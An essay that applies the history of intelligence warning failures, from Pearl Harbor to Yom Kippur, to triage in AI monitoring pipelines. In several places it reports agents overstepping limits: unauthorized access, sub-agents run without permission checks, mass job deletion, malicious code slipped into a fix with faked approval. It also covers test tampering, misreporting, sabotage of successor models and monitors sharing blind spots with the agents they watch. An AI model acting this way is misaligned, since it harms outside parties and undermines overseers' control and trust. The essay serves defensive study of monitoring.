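# Lessons from Intelligence Warning Failures for Triage in AI Monitoring

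## What warning failure is and how AI monitoring pipelines sort transcripts

A warning failure happens when a harmful event surprises the people responsible for preventing it, even though they had information about it or could have obtained it. The term also covers warnings that nobody acts on. Historians, official inquiries and intelligence officers have for decades studied such failures, from the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 to the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. The records of many failures are detailed enough to show who had which information and what they did with it.

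Companies that develop AI now do a similar job. They use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing code, running experiments or operating other software. Each run leaves a transcript, which records the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. There is also telemetry, which consists of machine records of activity outside the transcript, such as network, file and access logs. This is too much for staff to read, so developers use monitors, which are AI models or programs that read transcripts or telemetry and score them for misbehavior. Monitors flag items that may contain misbehavior, and people review a small selection of these flags. Triage means sorting the flags by likely seriousness to decide which ones people review.

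Intelligence services and AI developers both have to find very few real threats among a great many records, with little expert time. Intelligence writers use "signal" for information that points to the event in question and "noise" for everything else that competes with it for attention.

The ratio between the two can be extreme. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more such cases. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search turned up four incidents, or about one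 in 120 million transcripts. Anthropic already knew about all four, and the search found nothing else as severe. This search targeted one serious kind of event, so the ratio doesn't carry over to everyday monitoring, where milder misbehavior counts too.

Expert time is also limited. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what the agents had done. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the groups worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Their on-site work took six days instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage fees. Such an investigation goes deeper than triage, but 1,300 transcripts is very few for a company like OpenAI.

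### The stages of warning

Manuals divide intelligence work in slightly different ways, but a common sequence has five stages: collection, processing, analysis, warning and response. For example, a listening station records a coded naval message (collection). Clerks choose which of the day's messages to translate, then decrypt and translate this one (processing). An analyst compares it with other reports and judges what the fleet is about to do (analysis). Someone warns a commander in words clear enough to act on (warning), and the commander moves the ships or leaves them where they are (response). A message that drops out at one stage never reaches the next, and even excellent analysis doesn't help if the commander fails to act on it.

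An AI monitoring pipeline goes through nearly the same steps.

| Intelligence warning | AI monitoring pipeline | How a real case gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Coverage: the share of agent activity that a monitor actually reads | No monitor reads the transcript |
| Processing | A first monitor flags transcripts; a second filter discards likely false alarms; a model summarizes the rest | The monitor scores the case too low, or the filter discards the flag |
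| Analysis | Human review of the flags that remain | The reviewer decides that the flag needs no further action (a dismissal) |
| Warning | Escalation: passing the case to someone with more authority or expertise | The case sits in a queue or goes to the wrong person |
| Response | Stopping the agent, cutting off its access, repairing the damage | Nobody acts, or they act too late |

The analogy between intelligence work and AI monitoring is inexact in two ways. First, an intelligence service has to overhear or steal what it collects, whereas a developer owns the machines its agents run on and could in principle record everything. Gaps in coverage therefore come mostly from cost, engineering and oversights. Second, the first monitor does far more than a decryption clerk, because it judges whether an agent's behavior looks wrong. An intelligence service would count that as analysis, so most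 of the analysis in an AI pipeline happens before any person looks at a transcript.

Building such a monitor takes several rounds of work. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), outlines a process in which evaluators prepare the log data, design a scanner, check its results, and go back to improve it. CAISI, which uses AI tools to find agents cheating on its tests, worked out this process with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators.

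### What the monitors look for

The misbehavior varies widely in seriousness. In the mildest cases, an agent works around a restriction to complete a task a person gave it. These cases can be hard to distinguish from mistakes. A security blogger's digest of one company document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how outdated instructions led an agent at Anthropic to launch sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. One deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs.

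In more serious cases, agents act against outsiders or deceive the people checking their work. The same digest describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

The worst case developers have in mind is sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organization GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), gives the example of an agent that undermines a company's efforts to understand the risks of its own AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from the research group Apollo Research, describes how that could happen. Agents doing AI research could influence the training of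 their successors, or tamper with the tests of those successors, so that the company deploys an unsafe model without knowing it.

These kinds of misbehavior leave very different traces. A mass deletion is obvious, but a skillfully tampered test result looks like an ordinary one, and a monitor that reliably catches agents skipping permission checks may be of little use against tampering.

### Anthropic's pipeline from start to finish

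The best-documented pipelines rely on offline monitoring, which means reviewing an agent's actions after it has carried them out rather than blocking them beforehand. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about theirs. Most of the concrete examples available come from Anthropic because it has published the most detail, but this doesn't show that its monitoring is better or worse than anyone else's.

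Appendix 2.23 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's agents. According to the digest of that document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, two Claude models do the first reading. Claude Opus 4.6 sees only the text that the agent produced. Claude Opus 4.8 also sees the prompt, so it can compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do. That matters for a case like the deleted jobs, since deleting jobs is fine if it was the assignment. The monitors read some kinds of traffic in full and only a sample of others.

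According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. A second automated stage filters out false positives, and an AI model summarizes flagged material for the reviewers. People then manually review about 50 trajectories a week (a trajectory is one agent's run, roughly equivalent to a transcript). These reviewers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even when their aims are uncertain.

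In the last steps, judgment and response, a reviewer decides whether the activity is concerning and what to do about it. Some of the evidence on how well a company handles this stage is in its internal records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists what outside evaluators could ask to see: which flags go to reviewers and how quickly, how many flags the filters discard before a person sees them, and the logs of how staff dealt with earlier cases. Because review happens after the agent has acted, the response can limit the damage or prevent a repeat, but it can't prevent the action itself. Anthropic has separate measures for prevention, including sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), classifiers that block actions, and reviews of code changes.

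Problems can also come to light without a flag. In its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic listed several other channels: what employees notice in ordinary use, monitoring of proposed code changes, general security monitoring, and reports from outside users.

If 100,000 flags are one or two per thousand transcripts, the monitors process roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Fifty reviews then cover one transcript in every one or two million. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. People review one in every 2,000 flags.

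At ten minutes per flag, which is probably optimistic for a long agent run, reading all 100,000 flags would take about 16,700 hours a week, or more than 400 people working full time. Reading 50 would take a little over eight hours. No company is likely to hire 400 experts to read mostly false alarms, so catching real problems depends almost entirely on the automated stages choosing the right 50.

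Two cautions apply to the calculation. The Apollo group combined separate Anthropic disclosures, which may not cover exactly the same traffic or weeks. The pipeline has also kept changing. After the August report, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, which would lower the reviewed share further if the number of reviewers stayed the same. Neither caution changes the order of magnitude much. Anthropic has begun to report publicly on how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, as one of three quantities in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

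### OpenAI's escalation share

For comparison, Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories for review (one in 100,000 to one in 10,000).

According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI passed these to its safety oversight and security response teams. Many of the 1,000 came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehavior, so the number of genuine cases was smaller. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

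OpenAI's share is at least ten times Anthropic's, but the two measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers only coding agents and includes every alert above a severity threshold, while Anthropic's is the number of manual reviews per week relative to a much larger volume of activity. The weekly counts are close, at about 46 alerts for OpenAI (1,000 over five months) and 50 manual reviews for Anthropic, but that may well be a coincidence.

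The empty top category is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that OpenAI's agents did nothing that belonged in it or that the monitor missed what they did. As a check, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. GovAI replies that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases. That seems right, because employees are least likely to notice the sort of behavior the top category is for.

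### Recall, precision, false positive rate and base rate

To argue about whether a pipeline works, people use four basic measures. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, and 20 of them really do contain misbehavior. (The numbers are invented, and misbehavior is much more common in them than it is likely to be in practice.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehavior | 16 | 4 | 20 |
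| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all items that really contain the misbehavior: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor catches: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

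About three flags in four are wrong here, even with a 5% false positive rate, because harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. The 5% is the share of harmless transcripts that get flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. If misbehavior were rarer, precision would fall further even if the monitor's error rates stayed the same (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation).

Even if every one of Anthropic's weekly flags were wrong, the false positive rate of its first stage would be at most 0.1% to 0.2%. That is at least 25 times lower than the rate in the table, but the stage still produces 100,000 flags a week.

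Recall is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on knowing which cases the monitor missed. Researchers usually need a stand-in for the truth. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding and give it a priority score for human review. At a 1% false positive rate, these self-assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. (The target was misuse by users, not misbehavior by agents.) Because the stronger classifier stands in for the truth here, the 78% figure excludes harmful conversations that both systems missed, and recall across all harmful conversations could be lower.

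Each stage of a pipeline also has its own recall, and these rates multiply. Suppose monitors read 90% of agent activity, the first monitor flags 80% of the real cases in what it reads, the second filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive. If real cases are as common in the unread activity as in the rest, reviewers escalate 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 46%, of all real cases. The public can't do this calculation for real pipelines. Anthropic tests its monitors with planted cases (made-up examples of misbehavior) and reports how often the monitors flag them, but GovAI points out that it does not report how many get past the later filters and reach a person.

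## Why warnings fail: Pearl Harbor and the rival explanations

On the morning of December 7, 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. The attack killed 2,403 Americans and brought the United States into the Second World War. Seven administrative investigations and a congressional inquiry examined why it came as a surprise. The record of the congressional hearings alone fills 39 volumes, but historians still disagree about why the warning failed. Their disagreement is useful to anyone running an AI monitoring pipeline because each explanation puts the fault at a different stage, which changes what to fix first.

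### What Washington and Hawaii knew

American officers had considered the possibility of a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor well before it happened. An essay in E-International Relations recounts that in January 1941 the Navy's war plans chief prepared a letter warning that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or the base there. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote much the same in February. In March two senior air commanders in Hawaii listed a sudden air attack on the fleet among the possibilities and added that American intelligence might give no warning of it. The Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, describes the February and March documents in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), its digest of the congressional findings.

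The best American source was Magic, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. Very few people saw them, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned Americans were reading them. The Navy sometimes passed Kimmel a paraphrase. But *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, by the National Security Agency historian Frederick Parker, reports that nothing derived directly from Magic went to the commanders in Hawaii or the Philippines after July 1941. Parker thinks the commanders missed little of direct military use, because Japan's diplomats did not discuss where its fleet was going.

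Some of the diplomatic traffic, however, concerned spying. Japan had divided Pearl Harbor into a grid of five areas so that its agents could report more precisely where each American warship lay. Nobody told Kimmel about the grid. On November 15 Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to send these reports at irregular intervals, at least twice a week, and to take extra care over secrecy. American translators finished that message on December 3, but no senior officer in Washington saw much significance in it. The congressional committee concluded that the messages showed a particular interest in the base and should have been sent to Hawaii, though it declined to call the grid a bombing plan. Several other significant messages were not translated until after the attack because there were too few staff, including one in which Tokyo asked for the first time about certain of the fleet's defenses.

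On November 27 the Navy Department sent Kimmel a dispatch that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." The department expected an aggressive Japanese move within days. *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reproduces the text, which named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula to its south, and possibly Borneo as targets, but not Hawaii. General Walter Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, received a similar warning and an order to report what he had done about it. He replied that he had alerted his command against sabotage, and nobody in Washington told him that this was not enough.

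Meanwhile, radio analysts in Hawaii could not read Japanese warships' messages, but they tracked the ships by their call signs and the direction of their transmissions. On December 1 the call signs changed after one month instead of the usual six. The next day the fleet's intelligence officer told Kimmel that he had no reliable information on four of the carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters.

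On December 6 the FBI gave military intelligence a transcript of a phone call in which someone in Japan asked a member of Honolulu's Mori family about aircraft flights, searchlights and ships in the harbor. The Navy set the transcript aside for linguists to study. When an assistant intelligence officer took it to Short that evening, Short and his intelligence chief said the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious."

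The last warnings came on the morning itself. At 6:37 the destroyer USS Ward sighted a submarine's conning tower near the harbor entrance, and it attacked three minutes later, according to the captain's account in the U.S. Navy's *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack* (1941). An officer radioed a report at 6:45, and the naval district headquarters received it at 7:12. Submarine reports had come in throughout the previous year and none had ever proved true, so, as a U.S. Navy history explains, the officers on shore treated this one like the rest. They did order the gate in the harbor's net closed, and they tried to verify the sighting. At about 7:40 a second call reported that a patrol plane had sunk a hostile submarine. Bombs began to fall at 7:55. (An Army radar station had also picked up the approaching aircraft, and nobody acted on that either.)

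The Ward's crew had been right. *USS Ward (DD-139)*, by the Navy historian Samuel Cox (2016), recounts that researchers found the submarine on the seabed in 2002 with a shell hole at the base of its conning tower. Cox adds that the duty destroyer got under way because of the Ward's report and later sank a different midget submarine inside the harbor. The response to the report was therefore a response only to submarines.

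### Signals lost in noise

The best-known explanation comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, whose *Pearl Harbor* (1962) brought the language of signals and noise to the subject. She argued that the relevant material was there but surrounded by a mass of irrelevant material. Different agencies held different pieces, and nobody put them together. Some pieces got lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others down, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them.

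From August 1 to December 6, 1941, Americans deciphered 59 Japanese messages about ship movements in the Philippines, 23 about the Panama Canal and 20 about Pearl Harbor. Pearl Harbor accounted for about a fifth of the 102 messages. An analyst who ranked likely targets by this traffic would have put the Philippines first, with about three times as many messages as Pearl Harbor, and Japan did attack the Philippines within hours of the raid on Hawaii. So a good deal of what obscured the signals about Pearl Harbor was accurate information about other Japanese operations. A better filter would not simply remove such noise, because whether an item is noise depends on which event someone is trying to foresee.

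People also interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they already expect. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called the danger a "poverty of expectations," meaning a fixation on a few familiar threats. Kimmel's missing carriers are a good example, because silence from four carriers could mean they were in port or hiding. Many American officials held the Japanese in contempt, and many could not see why Japan would start a war with a much stronger country. Northridge's CIA article *Pearl Harbor* also examines how national stereotypes and wishful thinking affect an intelligence officer's judgment.

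An AI monitoring team that accepts Wohlstetter's account would start with how it sorts and combines flags. Suppose one monitor flags an agent for asking how a test is scored, a network log shows the same agent making an odd connection, and an engineer complains that the agent's results look too good. Reviewers who each saw only one of these signals could reasonably dismiss it, but a reviewer who saw all three together might not. The team would also write down in advance the kinds of misbehavior it most fears, including kinds it has never seen, and reserve some review time for them. Otherwise, reviewers will mostly see flags that resemble recent cases.

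### Information that nobody collected, or nobody read

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejected Wohlstetter's conclusion in a 1982 review for The New York Review of Books, arguing that the failure was "one not of analysis, but of collection." He accepted that false signals had obscured the picture, but pointed out that no intercept had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese officers carried messages about it by hand. Plenty of evidence pointed to war, but Kahn argued that nobody could logically have deduced a Sunday morning raid on one well-defended base from a general expectation of war. To predict the raid, the United States would have needed to start years earlier, with spies in Japanese government offices, regular flights over the Japanese fleet, listening posts on ships near Japan and a much larger codebreaking unit. Kahn returned to the subject in *The Intelligence Failures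 of Pearl Harbor* (1991).

Parker's research complicates this. American stations had intercepted thousands of Japanese naval messages in the months before the attack but could not read them. The main naval code, which Americans called JN-25, worked in two steps. A clerk first replaced each word or syllable with a five-digit number from a code book of about 30,000 entries. The clerk then added to each a second number from a 300-page book of random numbers, so that the same word looked different each time. American codebreakers understood the system and could often strip off the added numbers, but they had worked out too few of the code book's meanings to produce a readable text in time.

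They might have got further with more people. Most of the Navy's codebreakers and Japanese linguists were working on diplomatic messages, partly because the Army and Navy were competing for attention at the White House. The two services had agreed to process these messages on alternate days, and the Navy's share overwhelmed its small staff.

Analysts did not decrypt and translate the 1941 naval messages until 1945 and 1946. From October 21 the carriers had been training with modified torpedoes, and in early November they were to practice launching them against large warships at anchor. Three carriers were to carry extra fuel oil on deck. The fleet had requisitioned additional tankers and was rehearsing refueling at sea. Together these messages implied an attack on anchored warships far beyond Japan's normal supply range. None mentioned Pearl Harbor, so Kahn's statement about the intercepts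 still holds.

Parker thinks reading these messages at the time would possibly, even probably, have changed the early course of the war significantly. That may be somewhat too confident. The people who read them in 1945 knew what had happened and could pick out the few dozen that mattered. An analyst in November 1941 would have seen them among thousands of others, which is the problem Wohlstetter describes. Still, the messages about torpedo practice against anchored battleships were far more specific than anything Kimmel saw.

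Of the five stages of warning, then, processing accounts for much of the failure. AI developers are probably more exposed to this kind of failure than to the one Kahn described, because the records usually exist but there may be no monitor reading them. A team persuaded by Kahn and Parker would begin with coverage, listing every system in which agents can act, what record each system keeps, and which monitor, if any, reads it.

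A developer would then ask why it monitors some activity and not the rest. The Navy put its scarce experts on traffic that it could already read and that senior officials wanted to see. A developer could easily do the same by concentrating on coding transcripts, which are tidy and easy to score, while nobody reviews changes to training data. Adjusting a monitor's threshold will not find misbehavior in logs that the monitor never receives, just as more skill in reading Japan's diplomatic messages would not have located the carriers.

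### Midway as a test

Six months after Pearl Harbor, Japan sent a carrier force against Midway, an American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii, and this time the Americans were expecting it. *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (Levite, 1987) examines the two cases together. The comparison is useful because much stayed the same, including the enemy, the ocean, the codebreaking unit in Hawaii and the fleet's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton.

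The information had changed, though. After Pearl Harbor the Navy's codebreakers dropped the diplomatic work and concentrated on naval codes. According to a history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, nobody in Hawaii saw a completely current English text of a decrypted message until March 1942. By late May, Layton could give Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, a detailed forecast of the attack. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025) puts the interval between that forecast and the sighting of the Japanese carriers at nine days. That was just enough time to make emergency repairs to the carrier Yorktown and assemble three carriers at a waiting position called Point Luck.

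The thousands of additional decrypts seem to have made the difference because some were specific enough for analysts to act on, which favors Kahn and Parker over Wohlstetter. If noise had been the main problem in 1941, it is hard to see why decrypting more messages would have solved it, since analysts should have had more to sort through.

With only two cases, however, this test can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of changed expectations. By June 1942 the country was at war and had recently suffered a humiliating surprise, so Nimitz was far readier to believe bad news than Kimmel had been. There is also evidence that Kimmel's generation would have discounted a good forecast. Parker writes that in late 1941 commanders treated radio analysts' inferences from call signs and traffic patterns as something like "an elaborate rumor," even though the inferences were often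 accurate.

Wirtz (2026), in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost*, argues that Japanese mistakes contributed heavily to the American victory. Japan brought four carriers instead of six and tolerated one air strike after another until the seventh destroyed three of the carriers. This is a reason for caution about claims that intelligence won the battle, but it matters less for comparing warnings, because Nimitz received the forecast and moved the fleet before the Japanese made their mistakes at sea.

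Part of the disagreement between Wohlstetter and Kahn disappears if we ask separately whether anyone could have predicted the raid and whether Kimmel and Short knew enough to be on guard. Probably no one could have predicted it from what Americans had read by December 6, and here Kahn has the better case. The congressional committee thought the two commanders did know enough to be on guard, and Kahn himself faults them for not flying long-range patrols and alerting their forces. Those precautions required only the belief that war was close. In the same way, a developer can restrict what its agents can delete without knowing which of them will misbehave. It needs much more specific evidence to identify the one run in a million in which an agent does.

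### Specific warnings and receptive leaders

Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) generalizes from comparisons of this kind between intelligence failures and successes, covering terrorist attacks as well as conventional ones. He finds that warnings succeed when decision makers receive precise, tactical intelligence and are willing to listen and act, and that more imagination and better analysis are not the key. The letter of January 1941 lacked that precision. It was correct about how the war might begin, but it gave Kimmel no reason to act on one day rather than another.

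On this view, an AI monitoring team should first improve what a flag contains and decide who will receive it. A flag that reads "Possible deception, score 0.83" gives the recipient little to act on, as does a letter saying that war is likely. A better flag would state that the agent edited a test file at 14:10, then reported that all tests had passed, and still has permission to publish the code. It would also propose an action, such as suspending that permission. The recipient should have the authority to take that action and have agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify it.

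From Point Luck, Nimitz's carriers could defend Midway, or protect Pearl Harbor if Layton turned out to be wrong. Acting on a mistaken forecast would therefore have done fairly little harm. AI developers can limit the harm from false alarms in the same way by preparing small, reversible responses. Pausing one agent for an hour is a much easier decision than shutting down a research project, so a manager is more likely to do it on uncertain evidence.

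Precision takes time to acquire, though. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must choose between alerting a decision maker now and waiting to learn more, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. The choice depends on how the analyst weighs the signals and how fast the crisis is developing. The destroyer Ward's report was precise, since it described an attack on a submarine at a known time and place, but it reached headquarters only 43 minutes before the bombing. A warning's usefulness therefore depends on lead time as well as precision and receptiveness. In offline monitoring, the relevant lead time is the time left before the damage spreads or the agent repeats the action.

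### Remedies that create new problems

The political scientist Richard Betts is much more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent, and reforms decay after the shock that prompted them. He thinks the major failures come less from analysts who miss relevant data than from leaders who dismiss correct estimates. *Surprise Attack* (1982) develops the point; there he blames political leaders' disbelief rather than a lack of warning.

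Betts also thinks that most remedies trade one error for another. He cites the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when American decision makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to refined analysis, and the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when they disregarded warning signs because finished analyses played down the chance of war. A rule that corrected either mistake would have made the other more likely. Other proposals have similar problems. Worst-case analysis produces constant alarms, and colleagues can learn to ignore an appointed devil's advocate because objecting is the job.

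Someone who accepts this would not expect any single fix to cure the problem. A sensible first step is to list each remedy's drawbacks before adopting it. Lowering an alert threshold catches more real cases but also sends reviewers more harmless ones, and letting more staff read sensitive logs spreads warnings faster but makes leaks more likely. The next step would be to spend some of the monitoring budget on limiting the damage from missed cases, through backups, narrow permissions and the ability to undo an agent's work.

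Calling some failures inevitable doesn't mean their number is fixed. *Strategic Surprise*, from the Israeli institute INSS, argues against treating surprise as almost inevitable and concentrates on how intelligence services could prepare better. Midway also counts against the strong version of Betts's thesis, because an organizational remedy, moving codebreakers from diplomatic to naval messages, worked there. His pessimism seems more justified about leaders' judgment than about backlogs of unread messages, which more people or computing power can reduce.

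### Organizations that do not adapt

Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), a study of the CIA and FBI before September 11, 2001, emphasizes organizational causes. Zegart argues that the agencies failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War, even though people inside and outside them saw the need. Agencies resist changing their routines, politicians gain little from forcing them to change, and power in the US government is too divided for anyone to impose reform easily.

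The Navy had similar troubles in the 1930s. According to Parker, for most of the interwar period its communications chiefs had codebreakers study foreign ciphers mainly to make American ones safer, and less to learn what the messages said. That policy lasted until 1940 and 1941. Together with a reluctance to hire civilian trainees, it delayed the training of people the Navy later lacked.

The Navy also forgot things it had learned. In 1934 Admiral Frank Upham, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, endorsed a report based on the radio traffic of Japanese naval exercises. The report predicted that Japan would attack without declaring war or giving any other intentional warning. Upham recommended watching for a withdrawal of Japanese merchant ships to home ports, which he expected before any war. The Navy detected such a withdrawal in November 1941, but by then Upham had died and the report had been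 filed away.

The commanders in Hawaii also lacked a clear division of labor. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army would put its radar, guns and fighters on alert, but neither had taken the precaution that the other was relying on.

A team that follows Zegart would first give every known gap an owner and a deadline. The security and safety groups may each believe that the other reads an agent's network logs. Someone outside both groups should check, and should also find out which recommendations from the last few incident reports were carried out. Kahn and Parker describe what the Navy failed to read, and Zegart's argument helps explain why such a gap can last for years after someone has noticed it.

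For most AI developers, coverage is probably the best of these starting points. It takes comparatively little effort to check, and better triage, clearer flags and more receptive managers can't help with a case that no monitor reads. But the coverage list will quickly go out of date unless someone is responsible for updating it.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All of these explanations rest on cases whose endings are known, which distorts the evidence because signals seem clear once the disaster has shown what they meant. Wohlstetter therefore reconstructed the situation as it had looked to the participants. The harbor grid, for example, looked less like a map for bombers before December 7, when Japan was also collecting information on naval installations in Seattle, San Diego, Panama, Manila and elsewhere. Although the grid is the most famous missed signal of Pearl Harbor, it may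 have played little part in the attack. Japanese officers questioned after the war did not include the consulate's berthing reports among the information that the attacking force had used.

The choice of cases is a further problem. Wirtz notes that scholars have criticized intelligence studies for dwelling on a few well-known failures. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, observes that disasters always attract attention, while successful warnings can go unnoticed even inside the government because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted anything. A successful warning can even look like a mistake if the enemy calls off the predicted attack because it has lost the element of surprise.

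Studies of disasters also leave out false alarms, and without those nobody can tell whether dismissing a warning was unreasonable. Suppose a historian studies 20 disasters and finds that officials dismissed a warning before every one. If officials dismissed 2,000 similar warnings over the same years and the other 1,980 came to nothing, they were right 99% of the time. The officers who doubted the Ward's report had been receiving unconfirmed submarine reports for a year, so their doubt was understandable. The better criticism is that they could have taken wider precautions while they checked.

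High accuracy is also no great achievement when disasters are rare. Betts repeats a story about an official who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. Those two errors were the world wars, so his recall was zero despite his high accuracy.

Comparisons that include successes, like Levite's and Dahl's, are a partial answer. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) also includes one, comparing the attack with the Cuban missile crisis. But researchers can only compare the successes they know about. If the Americans had received the same forecast and still lost at Midway, the literature might not count that forecast as a success. Historical cases are therefore good evidence of how a warning can get lost, but not of how often that happens at each stage. An AI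 team can use them to decide where to look for similar failures, but not to set a threshold or a staffing level.

### What AI logs add

AI developers can fill some of these gaps from their own records, which can be nearly complete. If they keep every flag and dismissal, they can count the false alarms missing from the historical record, and they can check a random sample of transcripts that no monitor flagged. They can also reread old material once they learn what to look for. The Navy's codebreakers did this with the 1941 messages four years later, and Anthropic did it when it searched its stored transcripts for break-ins like the ones it already knew about.

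Replaying logs also helps protect against hindsight. After an incident, a team can mix its transcript with several hundred ordinary ones and give the batch to reviewers who have not heard about the incident. If hardly any of them flag it, the original reviewer probably wasn't careless, and the team should look for a fault in the evidence or the instructions.

Experiments can separate causes that are hard to distinguish in the history of Pearl Harbor and Midway, because researchers can rerun a case with one factor changed. To test Wohlstetter's idea about noise, a team could show reviewers the same misbehavior among 10 harmless flags or among 200. To test Dahl's idea, it could describe the same case vaguely to some managers and precisely to others, and see who acts.

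These advantages have limits. Logs contain only what someone arranged to record. Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than usual. Agents also change with each new model, so last quarter's false alarm rate may be a poor guide to next quarter's. The change of call signs in 1941 similarly disrupted methods that had worked until then. Mild misbehavior is common enough to study statistically, but the most serious kinds are so rare that developers will still have to reason about them from a handful of cases.

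American officials misjudged Japan partly because its leaders' reasoning was foreign to them. An AI monitor may have the opposite problem, because it may reason too much like the agent it monitors. At Anthropic, Claude models read the transcripts of Claude agents, and models from one developer share much of their training. If an agent wrongly convinces itself that a restriction doesn't apply, a monitor that reasons similarly may find the same argument convincing. A misaligned monitor might even favor related models deliberately, though models can share a blind spot without any such intention.

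Blind spots of this kind can make a second monitor much less valuable than it appears. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of real cases. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same cases, the pair will miss 20%, the same as one monitor alone. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. A team can estimate where by running both monitors on known bad cases and counting how many both miss, then repeating the test with a monitor from another developer or with human reviewers.

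## Checking that the monitors are running

A monitor produces no flags if it has stopped working or if it has read everything and found nothing wrong, and someone who sees only the flags can't tell which happened. A team therefore needs separate evidence that the monitor was on and receiving agent activity before treating a week without flags as reassuring. Israel's leaders lacked this kind of evidence in October 1973, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently found activity that their monitors were not reading.

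### Israel's listening devices in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973. Israel depended on reservists, and its leaders counted on at least 48 hours' warning to call them up. Much of their confidence came from secret listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection." The details are still classified, but Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* repeats the American journalist Howard Blum's description of them as battery-powered bugs on phone and cable lines under the sand outside Cairo. By his account, an Israeli signals unit could switch them on remotely to pick up phone calls and conversations in the rooms where the phones stood. The batteries did not last long, and replacing them would have meant sending commandos into Egypt.

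The devices had a good reputation. In May 1973, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, they indicated that it was only holding an exercise, and no war came. This success is doubtful, though. *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a profile in The Times of Israel, reports that Egypt had meant to attack in May and postponed at Syria's request.

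That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. To protect the remaining devices, the Israeli army stopped using them continuously and only ran a maintenance test for a few hours every few weeks. Only Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, could order them turned on.

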